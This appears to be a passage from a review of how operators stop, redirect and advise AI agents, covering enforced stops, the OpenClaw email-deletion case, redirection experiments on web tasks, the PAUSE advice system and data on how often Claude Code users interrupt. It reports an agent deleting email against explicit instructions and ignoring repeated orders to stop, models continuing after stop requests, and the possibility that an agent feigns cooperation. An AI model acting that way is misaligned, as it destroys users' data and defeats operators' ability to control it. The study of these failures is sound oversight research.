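The program would have stopped any model, so the 120 out of 120 result is not evidence about these models. An enforced stop is equally likely whatever the agent intends, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 1 as evidence about those intentions. It does limit further damage and give the operator time to read the records, but it works only inside the loop that the harness controls. Anyone able to insert the marker into a tool result could also halt the agent.

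An operator can learn from an agent's response to a stop request only if they know how the model normally responds. Suppose an agent that is doing something harmful always ignores the request. GPT-4o-mini also carried on in every harmless run, so carrying on would have a likelihood ratio of 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash carried on in 4 of 20 harmless runs, so the ratio would be 5, although with so few runs the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 17.

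When an agent stops on request, its behavior is harder to interpret, because an agent pursuing a goal of its own might stop to look cooperative. Munirathinam also tested only harmless jobs. The results therefore show which models tend to stop when asked, but they don't establish whether agents that stop are safe.

If an action could do damage, the operator should use the enforced stop before asking any questions. Requests to stop are better tested in drills, where ignoring one does no harm. An agent that reliably stops when asked during one task may not do so during another.

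### The agent that kept deleting email

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an OpenClaw agent running on a Mac mini to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting email in bulk anyway.

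Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes a screenshot of the chat. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She then sent three more messages, a minute apart: "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, one with a comment about looping until everything old was gone. Yue could not stop it from a phone, so she ran to the computer and killed the processes.

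Yue says that the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the resulting summary left out the instruction. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports Yue's statement that the agent lost the instruction in the real inbox, but does not mention compaction. OpenClaw's *Context Window & Compaction* (2026), in a version dated four days after the posts, describes compaction of this kind, so Yue's explanation fits how the software worked. But the diagnosis is Yue's own, and according to AIChief, the news site TechCrunch could not independently verify the case.

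The agent seemed to contradict the diagnosis when Yue asked whether it remembered the instruction not to act without approval. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes its answer: "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This is very weak evidence against the diagnosis, because Yue's question had just restated the instruction. The agent could have given the same answer whether the instruction had been in its context throughout or had only returned with the question.

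The chat history also could not show whether the agent still had the instruction. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, a later version of the documentation, the full conversation stays on disk, so the instruction would have been there either way.

The context at the moment of the first deletion would have been far more useful. If the summary left out the instruction, Yue was right, and the fix would be to put such rules in a file that the harness loads every time. If the summary included it, the agent acted against an instruction it could read, and moving the rule to a file might not help. The context might also have contained a competing instruction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one.

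Compaction doesn't explain why the agent carried on after the three orders to stop, because the orders were new. The harness may have held them until the agent finished its current work, or the model may have read them and continued, as GPT-4o did in the server check. Both would have looked the same on Yue's phone. The context for each later command would have shown whether the orders had reached the model.

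Yue may have come close to triggering a stop enforced by the software. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop". None of the messages in the screenshot contained only that word. If the software required an exact match, it would have treated "STOP OPENCLAW" as ordinary text for the model.

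Yue had reason to trust the agent, because the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. But if compaction was the cause, Yue could learn little about the risk from those weeks, because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction. A trial like this needs to run long enough for the harness to shorten the history at least once.

OpenClaw currently shows a divider in its control panel after it compacts a conversation, which would be a good time for the operator to check the summary. However, if the summary takes too long to generate, OpenClaw may remove older messages without one and post no notice in the chat. Stopping the agent doesn't undo a finished compaction, so an operator who resumes it should repeat any important instructions.

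### Changing the instructions during a web task

Operators more often want to redirect an agent than to shut it down. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested redirection on 165 web tasks involving a forum, a coding site, a shop's management system, a map and an online store. They had a language model split each task into an opening request and a later message that added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a condition. The agent needed this message to get the right answer, and received it 60 percent of the way through the run it would otherwise have made.

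The table shows how often three Claude models completed the final version of the task, with and without the message.

| Model | Added requirement: without / with | Corrected mistake: without / with |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% / 55% | 2% / 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% / 44% | 4% / 41% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% / 38% | 5% / 37% |

Three other models succeeded on 22 to 30 percent of the tasks with an added requirement. Withdrawing a condition made less difference, because agents often reached the right answer without being told about the change.

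These numbers show that agents can use a correction, but they don't measure how much the interruption itself hurt performance, because the runs without a message lacked necessary information. A comparison with agents that had the complete request from the start would show how many failures came from the interruption rather than the difficulty of the task.

The timing of the successes is more useful to an operator. When the message added a requirement, Opus completed about 50 percent of the tasks within ten actions of the message and 55 percent within thirty. So only about one in ten of the runs still unfinished after ten actions later succeeded, and the share was slightly lower for Sonnet and Haiku. If an agent has made no visible progress ten actions after a correction, it is probably time to check on it again. The right number of actions to wait will differ for longer tasks, since these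 ended after at most about 30 model calls.

In one map task, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the trip should start at Randyland, an art site. In the failed run, the agent may have acknowledged the change, but it left the old starting point in the "From" field and reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it updated the field and recalculated the route before answering. An operator who read only the reply could have missed the error, but checking the field would have revealed it. Zou and colleagues write that agents often rely on such outdated assumptions, but they did not count how often.

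The researchers also split tasks across up to three later messages. Opus completed 5 percent of tasks with none of these messages, 21 percent with one, 36 percent with two and 42 percent with all three. Some increase was inevitable because each message supplied something the agent needed. Mistral Large 3 gained much less, from 12 percent with one message to 14 percent with three. DeepSeek-V3.1 slipped from 21.2 to 20.6 percent with the third message. The researchers interpret this as later updates interfering with earlier ones, but the drop is a single task out of 165 and may well be chance.

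### Guidance before the first edit

In the web tasks, the researchers fixed the moment of the correction in advance, but a real operator has to choose when to step in. *PAUSE* (Patel, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing so when a coding agent first asks to edit the program's source code. By then the agent has usually read the relevant files and reproduced the bug. In 500 recorded runs of a small model, Qwen3-coder, the median first request came 60 percent of the way through the run.

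The system, also called PAUSE, blocks that first edit and sends the task and the transcript so far to a second, stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That model writes one repair plan, which the harness adds to the conversation as a user message. The agent then continues with its files and history intact, and may follow the plan or propose the same edit again.

Patel and colleagues compared this with two other ways of timing the advice. LivePlan requests advice when simple rules detect trouble, such as repeated actions or a skipped stage of the work. SICA has an overseer review the run periodically and decide whether to step in. They ran their tests on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 Python tasks, and SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine languages.

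| When the agent gets advice | Solved, Verified | Solved, Multilingual | Cost of advice, Verified | Cost of advice, Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 50.2% | 28.3% | none | none |
| After an alarm (LivePlan) | 61.8% | 39.3% | $26.10 | $16.41 |
| Before the first edit (PAUSE) | 65.0% | 43.0% | $26.13 | $23.68 |
| Periodically (SICA) | 67.6% | 44.3% | $231.71 | $159.63 |

All three kinds of advice helped a lot, but the differences between them are less certain. PAUSE solved more tasks than the alarm-based system on both sets, but neither gap was statistically significant (p = 0.11 and 0.18), and PAUSE's advice cost 44 percent more on Multilingual. Periodic review did slightly better than PAUSE, again not significantly, but its advice cost seven to nine times as much and the agent itself used about twice as many tokens.

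Alarms can miss an agent that is working in an orderly way towards the wrong repair. If it reads the right files, runs the tests and never repeats itself, no rule detects a problem. A pause at a fixed point doesn't require anyone to notice a problem first. But PAUSE waits for an edit request, so it can miss an agent that changes files through typed commands instead.

To test the timing more directly, Patel and colleagues restored failed runs to different points, obtained a new plan at each, and let the agent continue. They compared 161 tasks that they could restore at every point:

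| Point of the pause | Failed tasks recovered |
|---|---|
| After 20% of the actions | 43 |
| At the agent's last recorded thought before the first edit | 56 |
| Immediately before the first edit | 50 |
| After 90% of the actions | 50 |

The early pause did worst, perhaps because the adviser had little evidence. But none of the alternatives differed significantly from the second row, so the best moment to pause remains uncertain. The experiment also gave the agent the same number of new steps after every pause. In a live run, an agent that received advice after 90 percent of its actions might have too few steps left to use it.

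The content of the advice mattered much more. When the researchers resumed 223 failed runs without giving the agent a plan, 4.0 percent succeeded. The success rate rose only to 5.8 percent when they pointed to the agent's last thought as a possible cause of failure and asked it to reconsider, and to 5.4 percent when they gave it a plan from a separate copy of its own model. With a plan from GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate rose to 35.4 percent.

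Bad advice can also make an agent fail tasks it would otherwise solve. When the agent resumed work on 178 tasks it had originally solved, it failed 10 without a plan, 10 with plans from GPT-5.6 Sol, and 26 with plans from a weaker model.

The adviser in these experiments was always a model, and the successful adviser was far more capable than the agent it advised. A person supervising an agent that programs better than they do may have less to offer, except when the problem concerns what the person wants done.

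On one of the harnesses, the researchers also removed the agent's recorded thoughts from the transcript before sending it to the adviser. The agent solved 318 of 500 tasks, compared with 311 when the adviser had the thoughts. The code the agent had read and the results of its commands were evidently enough for planning a repair, but they may not be enough for detecting a hidden motive, which is a different task.

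### How often people interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, in ordinary use of Claude Code, people with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5 percent of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9 percent. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving each action in about 20 percent of sessions, and this share rose to over 40 percent by 750 sessions.

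Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and interrupt when it needs redirecting. The data also fit other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and the product's settings steered new users towards approving each action.

Experienced users' turns may also be longer. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) found that one prompt led to about 5 actions in sessions where the user seemed new to the subject and about 12 where the user seemed expert. Subject expertise differs from experience with Claude Code, but if turns lengthen similarly with experience, interruptions would fall from about 1 to about 0.75 per 100 actions, even though the rate per turn nearly doubles.

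Few interruptions seem to be emergencies. In a study that used a model to classify 500,000 of them, 32 percent supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7 percent, the user already had enough help to continue alone, and in 5 percent, the user had changed the requirements. The study did not measure how often an interruption prevented a mistake, or how many mistakes went uninterrupted.

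The agent also stops itself. On complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of its stops), and 11 percent of its stops were to get approval before acting. Because the agent pauses when it is unsure, these pauses offer little protection when it is confident but wrong.

Knowing the subject seems to help people recover when a session runs into trouble. Among troubled sessions, those with apparent experts ended in verified success 15 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for novices. Novices gave up with no code written in 19 percent of their troubled sessions, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. The method may explain part of this pattern, because a model rated expertise based partly on whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way around.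 Successfully redirecting the agent would therefore make a user more likely to be rated an expert.
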